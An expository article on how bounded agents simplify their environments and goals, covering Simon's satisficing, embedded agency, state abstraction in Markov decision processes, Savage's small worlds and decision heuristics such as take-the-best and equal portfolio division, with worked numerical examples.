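# Bounded agents, simplified reward functions and systematic error

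## Agents smaller than their environments

A bounded agent is a decision-maker with finite memory, computing time and information. People, firms, animals and computer programs are all bounded agents. None of them can keep track of everything around it, so each acts on a simplified picture of its surroundings. Giving an agent a goal adds a second simplification, because whoever states the goal has to do so in finitely many terms and will usually leave something out. Either simplification can be harmless, and a simpler picture sometimes leads to better decisions. But a missing detail can also cause systematic error, which is error that does not average to zero in some recurring kind of situation, so repetition does not cancel it. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, gave the subject much of its modern form in the 1950s, and economists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists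 have worked on parts of it since.

### Basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, and its environment is everything that those actions affect or that affects their results. For example, a commuter who decides each morning whether to cycle or take the bus is an agent. Those two options are her actions, and the streets, the weather and the bus service make up her environment. A state describes the environment at a given moment, in as much detail as the model allows, such as "raining, ten past eight, bus late". A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state it can distinguish, such as "cycle when it is dry, take the bus when it is wet".

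A reward function assigns numbers, called rewards, to states, actions or outcomes, and the agent tries to maximise their expected total. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the commuter cares only about short journeys, so her reward is minus the number of minutes she travels. The bus always takes 30 minutes. The bicycle takes 20 in dry weather and 50 in a storm. If the chance of a storm is 20 per cent, cycling takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 minutes on average, so she should cycle. At 40 per cent the average is 32 minutes, so she should take the bus. The two options are equally good when the chance of a storm is one in three.

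Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, just as most people would rather have £100 today than £100 next year. The usual method multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value, and an endless stream of one unit per step adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit.

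An abstraction is a mapping that treats several states as one. The commuter uses one when she counts drizzle, rain and hail all as "wet". A heuristic is a decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information or computation. She uses one when she decides by glancing out of the window without checking the forecast.

### What expected-utility maximisation demands

The commuter could do her sum because she had two actions, two kinds of weather and a reliable probability. Mid-twentieth-century economic theory assumed that people could do the same sum for choices in general. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what this would take. The model has a set of alternatives, a possibly smaller set that the chooser considers, a set of outcomes, and a pay-off *V*(*s*) for each outcome *s*. If the chooser picks alternative *a*, outcome *s* follows with probability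 *P*ₐ(*s*). The classical rule is to pick the alternative with the largest sum of *V*(*s*) × *P*ₐ(*s*) over all outcomes.

To follow it, the chooser must know exactly what every outcome would involve, with no unanticipated consequences. She must assign each outcome a pay-off and rank the pay-offs consistently, even when choosing between jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. She also needs a definite probability for everything that might happen. Simon reported no evidence that people do, or can, perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. But he acknowledged that he could not rule out an unconscious mind that calculates better than the conscious one, and he described the basis for his own alternative as "casual empiricism".

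Simon's example of a house sale shows how much an agent may need to know to choose optimally. Each day the seller sets a price at which she will accept an offer. The best acceptance price for a given day equals the sale price she can expect if she turns down that day's offers and continues optimally afterwards. Say she has three days left and gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000. On the last day she must take the offer she gets, which averages £250,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above £250,000. Half the time she will get such an offer, averaging £275,000, and otherwise she will go on to the last day. Her expected sale price from the second day on is therefore £262,500, which is the acceptance price she should set on the first day. The calculation is short only because the example supplies the distribution of offers. A real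 seller would need virtually complete information about the offers on every later day. Simon expected her to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers came in.

In 1956 he added that organisms seem to adapt well enough to get by without optimising (he called this "satisficing"), and that properties of their environments let them simplify further.

### Counting the states

Simon's objection was partly that agents lack knowledge, which they might acquire. Learning does not remove a second limit, the number of states an environment can have. An environment described by 100 features with two values each, such as wet or dry, has 2^100 distinct states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all.

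Storage runs out sooner. A policy that chooses between two actions takes one bit per state when stored as a table. A trillion bits (125 gigabytes) is enough for about 40 binary features, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. Each additional feature doubles the table, so going from 40 features to 100 would require doubling the memory 60 times.

In general, a cleverer encoding cannot get round this, because a memory of *M* bits has 2^*M* possible configurations and so can represent at most 2^*M* different policies. With 100 two-valued features, there are 2^(2^100) policies that choose between two actions. A trillion bits can represent only a vanishing share of them, and the same is true of the memory of any agent of realistic size.

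### Agents inside the world they model

So far the agent has been separate from its environment. Simon had already remarked that part of a chooser's "environment" may lie within its own skin, because its computing limits constrain it just as its top running speed does. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this the central problem. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen, acts on only through the controller, and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and is made of the same material as the rest of it.

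Emmy cannot hold a full model of her world, because it would have to include every detail of Emmy herself, and that part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else. For finite memories, this again follows from counting. A memory with *n* bits has 2^*n* configurations, and a part of it with *m* bits has 2^*m*. If *m* is smaller than *n*, some different states of the whole must share one description in the part, which makes the self-model an abstraction. The limit applies to the agent's complete state at a given moment, but not to its design. A program can contain a full description of its own source code through a technique called quining, as one of Demski and Garrabrant's toy agents does.

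More memory would not remove every difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road that is still being built, where the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map of the road can then be accurate, however large it is. Agents that try to predict one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, can face the same problem.

Emmy loses some of the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning as well as precision. A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. The theoretical ideal is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment at once. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so unlike a small agent in a large world, it is larger than any environment it considers. When the true environment is missing from an agent's collection, one guarantee still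 holds. The agent's predictions, measured by a logarithmic score, fall behind those of any hypothesis in the collection by no more than a fixed amount. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match real frequencies, and its estimate of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad.

They also concede that an agent much smaller than its world might still know the exact physical laws and starting conditions, which weakens the argument from size. Such an agent would have the right model but be unable to work out most of its consequences. Whether a world is too big for an agent therefore depends on how many states the world has, how briefly it can be described, and how much computation that description requires.

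### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a policy from rewards, have made the gap in size a working assumption. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment. In an earlier talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed stated the hypothesis and its consequence, that the agent cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state onwards.

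An agent smaller than its environment should therefore keep learning. If the commuter can remember only one season's road conditions, she may do better to relearn them every few months than to store an average for the whole year. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turned this idea into two requirements for a test environment. Extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

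Earlier formal versions capped the agent's memory, computation or energy use. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such caps can be arbitrary and can cancel the benefit of building a larger agent. They instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. Their environment can simulate any algorithm, and each small region of it changes according to the same local rule. The agent is a finite machine running in one part of that environment, with inputs, outputs and an internal state that it updates. Because the internal state is finite, the agent cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

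They then propose a quantity for the agent to maximise, which they call interactivity. It rests on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

interactivity = *K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program generates its whole future. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict the next flip. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible score lies between two bounds that depend on its capacity.

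No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiments use prediction error instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's squared error minus the learning copy's. The agent observes only its own actions. To score well, its policy must produce action sequences that the learning copy learns to predict better than the frozen copy does.

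Two kinds of policy network were tested on this task. A deep linear network stacks layers of weighted sums, while a ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between the layers, which makes it nonlinear. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up with actions that looked like a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score considerably, while widening the layers raised it only marginally.

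This experiment does not test the big world hypothesis, because it contains no outside world and its objective builds in the need to keep learning. Once the predictor stops changing, the frozen copy and the learning copy make the same errors, so the score is zero by definition. An agent with a different objective, such as short journeys to work, might do well with a policy that never changes. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and a general ability to adapt as speculative. The collapse of one nonlinear design on one synthetic task also does not show that nonlinear networks adapt badly elsewhere.

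### Large worlds with simple structure

The counting argument gives all possible policies equal weight, but an agent needs only one good policy. Suppose that, out of the 100 features, the best action depends only on whether it is raining and whether the buses are running. A table with four entries then works as well as one with 1.3 × 10^30. There are 4,950 possible pairs of features, so an agent can record which pair matters in 13 bits and store the actions in 4 more.

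Chess is partly like this. Simon took two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about 10^24 legal variations. By searching only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, and Simon pointed out that the method depends on a fair share of won positions in chess being recognisable as won.

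Lewandowski and colleagues give Conway's Game of Life as an example of an environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells that can simulate any computer. But a cell's next colour depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours, so a table with 512 entries is enough to predict the next step anywhere on the grid. A table for predicting a cell's colour three steps ahead would need about 5.6 × 10^14 entries, because that colour depends on 49 cells. An agent can avoid storing this larger table by applying the one-step rule three times, but this takes computing time.

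According to the University of Edinburgh slides, Dong and colleagues' *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2022) proves that a bounded agent with a suitable learning method falls short of the best unbounded agent by at most an amount that depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. This result is more reassuring in cases where that amount is small.

We can infer from the number of states in an environment that a finite agent must ignore some detail, but not whether that detail would change the right action. Suppose that a second environment has 100 features, like the commuter's, and that each is independently on or off with equal probability. The right action is "left" if an even number of features are on and "right" if the number is odd. Both environments have 2^100 states, but the commuter can ignore 98 features and lose nothing, while an agent in the second environment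 that misses a single feature does no better than a coin flip.

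## When a detail matters to a decision

A forager tells mushrooms apart by colour only. Nine in ten of the brown mushrooms in her wood are edible and worth +10, and one in ten is a poisonous lookalike worth −50. Leaving a mushroom is worth 0. If she eats every brown mushroom, she averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so eating them is the best rule available to her. If she could recognise the lookalikes and leave them, she would average 0.9 × 10 = +9. Her inability to tell the two kinds apart therefore lowers her average by 5 per mushroom.

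Let *p* be the share of lookalikes among the brown mushrooms. Eating them all earns 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p* per mushroom on average, which falls to zero when *p* is one in six. If lookalikes are more common than that, she should leave every brown mushroom. The missing detail reduces her average reward per mushroom by 50*p* when she eats them all, and by 10(1 − *p*) when she leaves them all. This reduction is largest, about 8.3, when *p* is one in six, so the ability to recognise lookalikes is worth most to her when her two rules are equally good.

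### Consequential detail

A consequential detail is a difference between states that, if ignored, leads the agent to a worse action. To make this exact, suppose that an agent treats a group of states as one. Within the group, state *s* occurs with probability *w*(*s*), and action *a* is worth *Q*(*s*, *a*) there. The value loss, which is how much worse the agent does than it would with full detail, is then

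value loss = Σ *w*(*s*) max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − max Σ *w*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where each maximum is over actions. Before the minus sign, the agent picks the best action separately in every state. After it, the agent picks one action for the whole group. For the mushrooms this gives 9 − 4 = 5. The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a single action is best in every state of the group.

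Most real details fail this test. It may make no difference whether a mushroom grew on the north or south side of a log. Other details change how good a situation is without changing the best action. Suppose half the edible mushrooms are large and worth +14, and the other half are small and worth +6. The forager should eat both sizes, so she loses no reward by ignoring size, although her estimate of +10 is wrong by 4 every time.

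Whether a detail matters also depends on the agent's options. Size starts to matter if the forager finds two edible mushrooms and can carry only one. If she is starving and going without food is worth −60, she should eat even a lookalike, so knowing which mushrooms are poisonous would no longer change what she does, though the poison is as harmful as before. When the poison does matter to her decision, a test that identifies lookalikes is worth using if it reduces her reward by 3 per mushroom, but not if it reduces it by 6.

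### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage considered when a person can safely treat one decision in isolation from the rest of life in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) summarises his system, which contains states of the world, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and a person's preferences between acts. If those preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine how probable the person takes each event to be.

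Savage wrote that, in principle, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. The grand world is the set of states relevant to that decision. He admitted that this was highly unrealistic and that people actually divide their lives into smaller problems. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment he would get from each option as certain. But the convertible is fragile and only worth having if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he spent it.

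Savage calls the simplified problem a small world. It divides the states of the grand world into groups and treats each group as one state. Its consequences, such as "own the convertible", are really acts in the grand world whose results are uncertain.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his postulates and gives events the same probabilities as the grand world does. He called it a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the postulates but its probabilities need not be right. Let *h* and *g* be two small-world consequences, with *h* the better one. If *P* is the grand-world probability and *E* the expected value, a pseudo-microcosm gives an event *B* the probability

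*P*′(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × *E*(*h* − *g*, given *B*) / *E*(*h* − *g*)

Suppose dry and wet summers are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one. Having no car is worth 0. Jones will prefer a lottery ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is dry to one that wins it if the summer is wet. The formula gives *P*′(dry) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. An observer who inferred Jones's beliefs from his choices between such tickets would conclude that he thinks a dry summer is three times as likely as a wet one.

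Jones's choices look coherent, since he prefers the convertible to no car in either kind of summer. They are also the right choices among those tickets, because the distorted probabilities exactly offset the missing detail. The harm comes when he uses the 0.75 figure for other decisions. Suppose someone offers him a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if the summer is dry. At 0.75 the bet looks worth $75, but it is worth $50, so he would lose $10 on average by taking it.

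Adding a cash prize to the lottery would expose the mistake. If money is worth the same to Jones in any weather, he will be indifferent between winning it in a dry summer and winning it in a wet one, which contradicts his choices about the convertible. Savage showed that two different prizes with constant value are enough to guarantee correct probabilities in a small world that satisfies his postulates. But to know that a prize has constant value, Jones would have to consider the whole grand world. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he could not find a practical criterion for recognizing one, and called this "ground for caution". He was most confident about lotteries with numbered tickets in a drum, because the number drawn is unrelated to how much a person will enjoy the prize.

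Savage's test concerns the accuracy of probabilities, not value loss. The forager may know that exactly one in ten brown mushrooms is poisonous and value them correctly at +4. Her small world then contains no false probabilities, but she still loses 5 per mushroom.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds instead of finding them ready-made. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy between a decision and a gamble in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. It is nearly exact for the numbered tickets and much looser for Jones's car. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that modern Bayesians treat Savage's theory as the rational way to make every choice, although Savage called it "preposterous" to apply it outside a small world.

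"Small world" has a slightly different meaning in this later debate. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains it with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. Jones's lottery is a small world in this sense if he can think through every relevant possibility beforehand.

### Merging states in a series of decisions

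The forager's loss came from a single choice. When an agent makes a series of choices, a detail can also matter because of what happens later. Researchers in reinforcement learning model such series as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. It also has a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The optimal action value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on.

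An abstraction turns an MDP into a smaller one by merging states. The rewards and transition probabilities of a merged state are weighted averages over its members. This averaging can lead to worse decisions even if the merged states share the same best action.

Suppose the forager reaches a fork. The left path is steep, with a reward of −1, and leads to a rich clearing where gathering has a reward of 10. The right path has a reward of 0 and leads to a poor clearing where gathering has a reward of 2. She should gather in either clearing, so once she arrives she does not need to know which one she is in. But if she merges the clearings before planning her route, with equal weights and no discounting, the merged clearing is worth 6. The left path then seems worth 5 and the right path 6. She goes right and gets 2, when she could have had 9, because merging the clearings removed a difference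 that affects the best action at the fork.

Her coarse categories can still express the optimal policy, "go left, then gather", but she fails to find it because she calculated with the averaged value.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction by what states must have in common to be merged. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the first paper's results for planning and for Q-learning, a standard method that updates estimates of action values after each step of experience.

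| What merged states must share | Best plan for the merged problem | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Optimal in the full problem | Finds an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal in the full problem | Finds an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values, for all actions | Optimal in the full problem | Finds an optimal policy |
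| The best action and its value | Optimal in the full problem | Gives optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent follows a fixed policy while learning |
| The best action only | Sometimes suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

The two clearings share only their best action, so only the kind of abstraction in the last row would merge them. Walsh and colleagues add that methods which search policies directly, without estimating values, may still work with this kind.

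They also give an example in which stricter requirements force an abstraction to keep useless detail. The agent moves around a grid, and each state records two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, which the agent never has reason to do. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values must still keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action. One that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the two coordinates. One that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and planning with it produces a suboptimal policy.

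### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact matches between states can be rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated an MDP at random with 100 states and three actions, and no two of its states had identical optimal action values. They therefore allowed near matches. If an abstraction merges states only when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action, then

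value loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the difference in value, from any starting state, between the optimal policy and the best policy for the merged problem. The bound holds for any choice of weights within the merged states.

The proof first bounds the errors in the merged problem's action values. Averaging over a group changes a value by at most ε, but the value of an action includes the values of later states, which are also averages. An error one step later counts γ times as much, and an error two steps later γ² times as much, so the total error is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

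In a single choice, the best action can look worse than it is by up to ε/(1 − γ), and another action can look better than it is by the same amount. If the agent acted optimally afterwards, it would therefore fall short of the best value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But it keeps choosing in the same way, so it can fall short by that much again at every later step. The discounted sum of these shortfalls is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is the bound.

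The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000ε, so guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 requires an ε of 0.00005 or less, on a scale where action values can run from 0 to 100.

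The loss can be small even when the bound is uninformative, because the bound depends on how large the differences in value are, not on whether they change the best action. For example, the values of eating a large and a small mushroom differ by 8, yet merging the two sizes causes no loss.

Abel and colleagues also measured actual losses in five simulated tasks with γ = 0.95, where the bound becomes uninformative at ε = 0.025. In a grid of ten rows and four columns with rewards along the top, all the states in a row are equivalent, so merging them reduces 40 states to 10 with no loss. In a task where a taxi must deliver passengers, merging caused no loss up to an ε of about 0.025, but performance fell sharply beyond that, because an agent that lacks a detail it needs to complete the delivery receives no reward. In the random MDP, performance declined gradually, since many other policies were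 nearly as good as the best one. The loss from a given ε therefore depends heavily on the task. All of these tasks have fixed transition probabilities, unlike a game against an opponent who adapts.

### Agents with a fixed capacity

A bounded agent often has to work the other way round, starting with a fixed amount of memory and deciding which details to keep. In 2025 Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, analysed this problem with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses information. Their agent's internal states can carry at most *R* bits of information about the true state. *D*(*R*) is the smallest average mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the optimal policy that *R* bits allow. They measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far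 apart two probability distributions are, and prove that

value loss ≤ √*D*(*R*) / (√2 (1 − γ)²)

For far-sighted agents, this bound is also informative only when *D*(*R*) is very small. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes uninformative once *D*(*R*) reaches 0.0002. If the optimal policy is deterministic, that corresponds to choosing a different action about once in 5,000 steps. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be uninformative at low capacity, and offer an alternative for such cases. At this discount factor, however, the alternative becomes uninformative at an even smaller mismatch, about 0.0001.

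Their simulations show more about how performance declines. An agent starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid, with its goal in one of two possible cells. If those cells are on opposite edges, one bit is nearly enough, because the agent only needs to know whether to go up or down. With less than one bit, its performance collapses. If the cells are at adjacent corners, perfect behaviour takes more information, but the two routes share moves, so an agent with very low capacity does better than it would with opposite edges. The amount of information needed for perfect behaviour therefore doesn't determine how much an agent loses when it has less.

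What the low-capacity agent gave up depended on the goals. It divided its moves between the two goals when they were equally easy to reach and equally frequent. When one was closer, it specialised in that one, and more strongly if that goal also appeared more often.

One weakness of this approach is that *D*(*R*) measures how far a policy departs from the optimal one, not how much reward it loses by doing so. The forager, for example, has zero bits of information about which brown mushrooms are poisonous. The optimal policy eats 90 per cent of them. Her closest imitation is to eat each one with probability 0.9, which earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average. Always eating also requires zero bits, and it earns 4. If one in five were poisonous, imitation would mean eating 80 per cent of them, at an average of −1.6 per mushroom, while leaving them all would earn 0. Turner and colleagues describe their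 policy as the best one available at a given capacity. It is the best at imitating the optimal policy, but it doesn't always earn the most.

### Finding out which details matter

To apply the test of Abel and colleagues exactly, an agent needs the optimal action values in every state. An agent with those values would already know what to do, so it would have no need to simplify the problem. Abel and colleagues recognise this difficulty with exact abstraction and hope that approximate values will be available before the problem is fully solved. They did not test this in their experiments, because they solved each MDP before merging its states. In his later thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel explicitly required an abstraction to be efficient to learn, as well as to preserve near-optimal behaviour and reduce the time needed for planning or learning.

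An agent could instead compare rewards and transition probabilities directly, without first solving the problem. Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for this method, but it is much weaker and grows with the number of states. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, it is uninformative once rewards and transition probabilities differ by about 0.000013. The comparison also requires a true model of the environment, as Jong and Stone point out, and a learning agent usually lacks one. Dearden and Boutilier started from the written description of a planning problem and removed terms with a negligible effect. This is quick and still limits the loss, but someone must first write an accurate description.

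Several researchers solve some problems in full, despite the effort, so that the agent can reuse what it learns. Jong and Stone consider discovering structure harder than learning a policy, so they proposed finding abstractions in easy problems and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related problems and keep every feature that was relevant in at least one of them. They warn that these features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) applies a similar idea to actions. In its example, a pharmacy that cannot stock every drug looks for a small selection that contains a near-best drug for each patient. It can leave out a group of similar drugs with little loss if those drugs are rarely the best choice for anyone.

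Starting with coarse categories and adding details one at a time, keeping the ones that help, can fail because a detail may be worthless without the others. When the right action depends on whether an odd or even number of features are on, no feature helps until the agent has all of them. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found another obstacle in probabilistic planning, where merging states into groups can supply a lower bound for the original problem. In some cases, every possible way of splitting a group in two made the bound worse. They had expected that a split could only improve it, as it does in planning without chance.

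Even with suitable categories, an agent that learns from recorded data may not find the right policy efficiently. Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that efficient learning requires more than the ability to represent the optimal action values, even when the data cover the environment well.

### Details the agent has never conceived

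All of these methods choose among distinctions that the agent, or its designer, can already describe. Unawareness, unlike ordinary uncertainty, means lacking the relevant concept altogether. The forager is uncertain: she knows that one brown mushroom in ten is poisonous, and she values an unidentified one at +4. Suppose a second forager has never heard of lookalikes and has happened to eat only edible mushrooms, so she values a brown mushroom at +10. If both can choose between a brown mushroom and a handful of safe berries worth +6, the first will take the berries and the second will take the mushroom.

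The second forager cannot discover her mistake by calculating the value loss, because the formula adds up only the states she has listed. She lists one kind of brown mushroom, so the calculated loss is zero. Enlarging her small world might not help either. Savage argued that a person can usually extend a small world until it satisfies his postulates, but the person has to think of the distinctions to add.

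Experience can partly make up for this. A forager who has eaten hundreds of brown mushrooms may learn that they are worth +4 on average without knowing why. Because most meals are good and a few are terrible, she may suspect that she is overlooking something. If the poison took weeks to act, she might never connect the illness with the mushrooms.

A learner can also allow for surprises in advance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) calls a world large when the learner does not know or anticipate every relevant aspect of its situation, and considers learning methods that stay open to new concepts. After *n* mushrooms, the second forager might give a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) that the next is of an unfamiliar kind. After 99 mushrooms, that is 1 per cent. To decide whether to eat the next one, she also needs to know how bad an unfamiliar kind could be. If an unfamiliar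 kind is worth −50, eating is worth about +9.4 on average, but if it is worth −5,000, eating is worth about −40. She would have to choose such a figure for a kind of mushroom she cannot yet describe.

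## What heuristics leave out and why they often work

Real agents rarely know exactly what each action is worth in every state. They have to estimate it from limited experience, and their estimates are partly wrong. As a result, an agent can sometimes do better by ignoring a detail that matters than by trying to account for it. An agent that knew the exact values could never do worse than one that ignored the detail.

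A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by fixing her gaze on it and adjusting her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed or spin, or anything about the wind. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives this as an example of a heuristic. Many of the other heuristics it covers make predictions from clues, which psychologists call cues. Such a heuristic can ignore some of the cues, differences in how informative they are, or the overlap between them.

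### Take-the-best and equal weighting

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. Each cue has the value 1 if it suggests a high score and 0 if it suggests a low one. The user first ranks the cues by validity. If a cue points to the right option in *R* past pairs and to the wrong one in *W*, then

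validity = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Pairs in which both options have the same cue value do not count. To compare two new options, the user then follows three steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
2. If one option has a 1 and the other does not, choose the one with the 1 and stop.
3. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if there are none left.

In the full version, the user first checks which options she recognizes. If she recognizes only one, and recognized options tend to score higher, she chooses that one.

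Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate the method with American cities. Here are four of them, with the cues in order of validity:

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
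| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Los Angeles and Chicago differ on the first cue, rent control, so take-the-best stops there and correctly picks Los Angeles. The same cue leads the user to wrongly pick New York over Chicago. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last of the six cues, so that comparison uses all of them. Over the six possible pairs, take-the-best gets five right and uses two cues on average.

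Equal weighting, also called tallying, counts the 1s and picks the option with more of them. It uses every cue but ignores how informative each one is. In this table it makes the same five correct choices and the same mistake.

The usual statistical alternative is multiple regression, which weights the cues to best fit past data. Because it fits all the weights together, it can allow for overlap between cues such as poverty and unemployment.

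### Predicting new cases

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The tasks included predicting which of two houses would sell for more, which of two professors earned more, and which of two Chicago schools had more dropouts. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest.

Regression fitted the first part best, but on the new cases take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, equal weighting 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used all the available cues, an average of 7.7. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

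The test limits what we can conclude. Most of the data sets were small, which makes weights hard to estimate. The researchers also reduced numerical cues to "above the median" or "below the median", so regression could not use the finer differences. Some complex methods did better than regression. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that, on the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network that estimated the dependencies between cues was up to three points more accurate than take-the-best on average, but it used days of computing time.

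Another experiment tested the order of the cues. The task was to judge which of two German cities had more inhabitants, using nine cues and all 83 cities with more than 100,000 people. The researchers found which of the 362,880 possible cue orders worked best on a random half of the cities, then tried it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. On the new cities, that order did worse than simply ranking the cues by validity.

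Chater and colleagues used the same city task in 2003 to compare take-the-best with a neural network and other nonlinear methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when all of them learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. The test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton reran the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

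### Dividing a portfolio equally

An investor faces a similar problem when she decides how to divide her money among *N* assets. In theory she should consider each asset's mean return and variance, and how closely the assets move together. The simplest heuristic ignores all of this and puts 1/*N* of the money into each.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven data sets of monthly returns and found that none of the models was consistently better. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of that return. In an earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), the best possible portfolio of US stock-market sectors, chosen with hindsight, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal division. When the standard optimising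 model was instead used to choose each month's portfolio from the previous 120 months of data, its ratio was 0.08.

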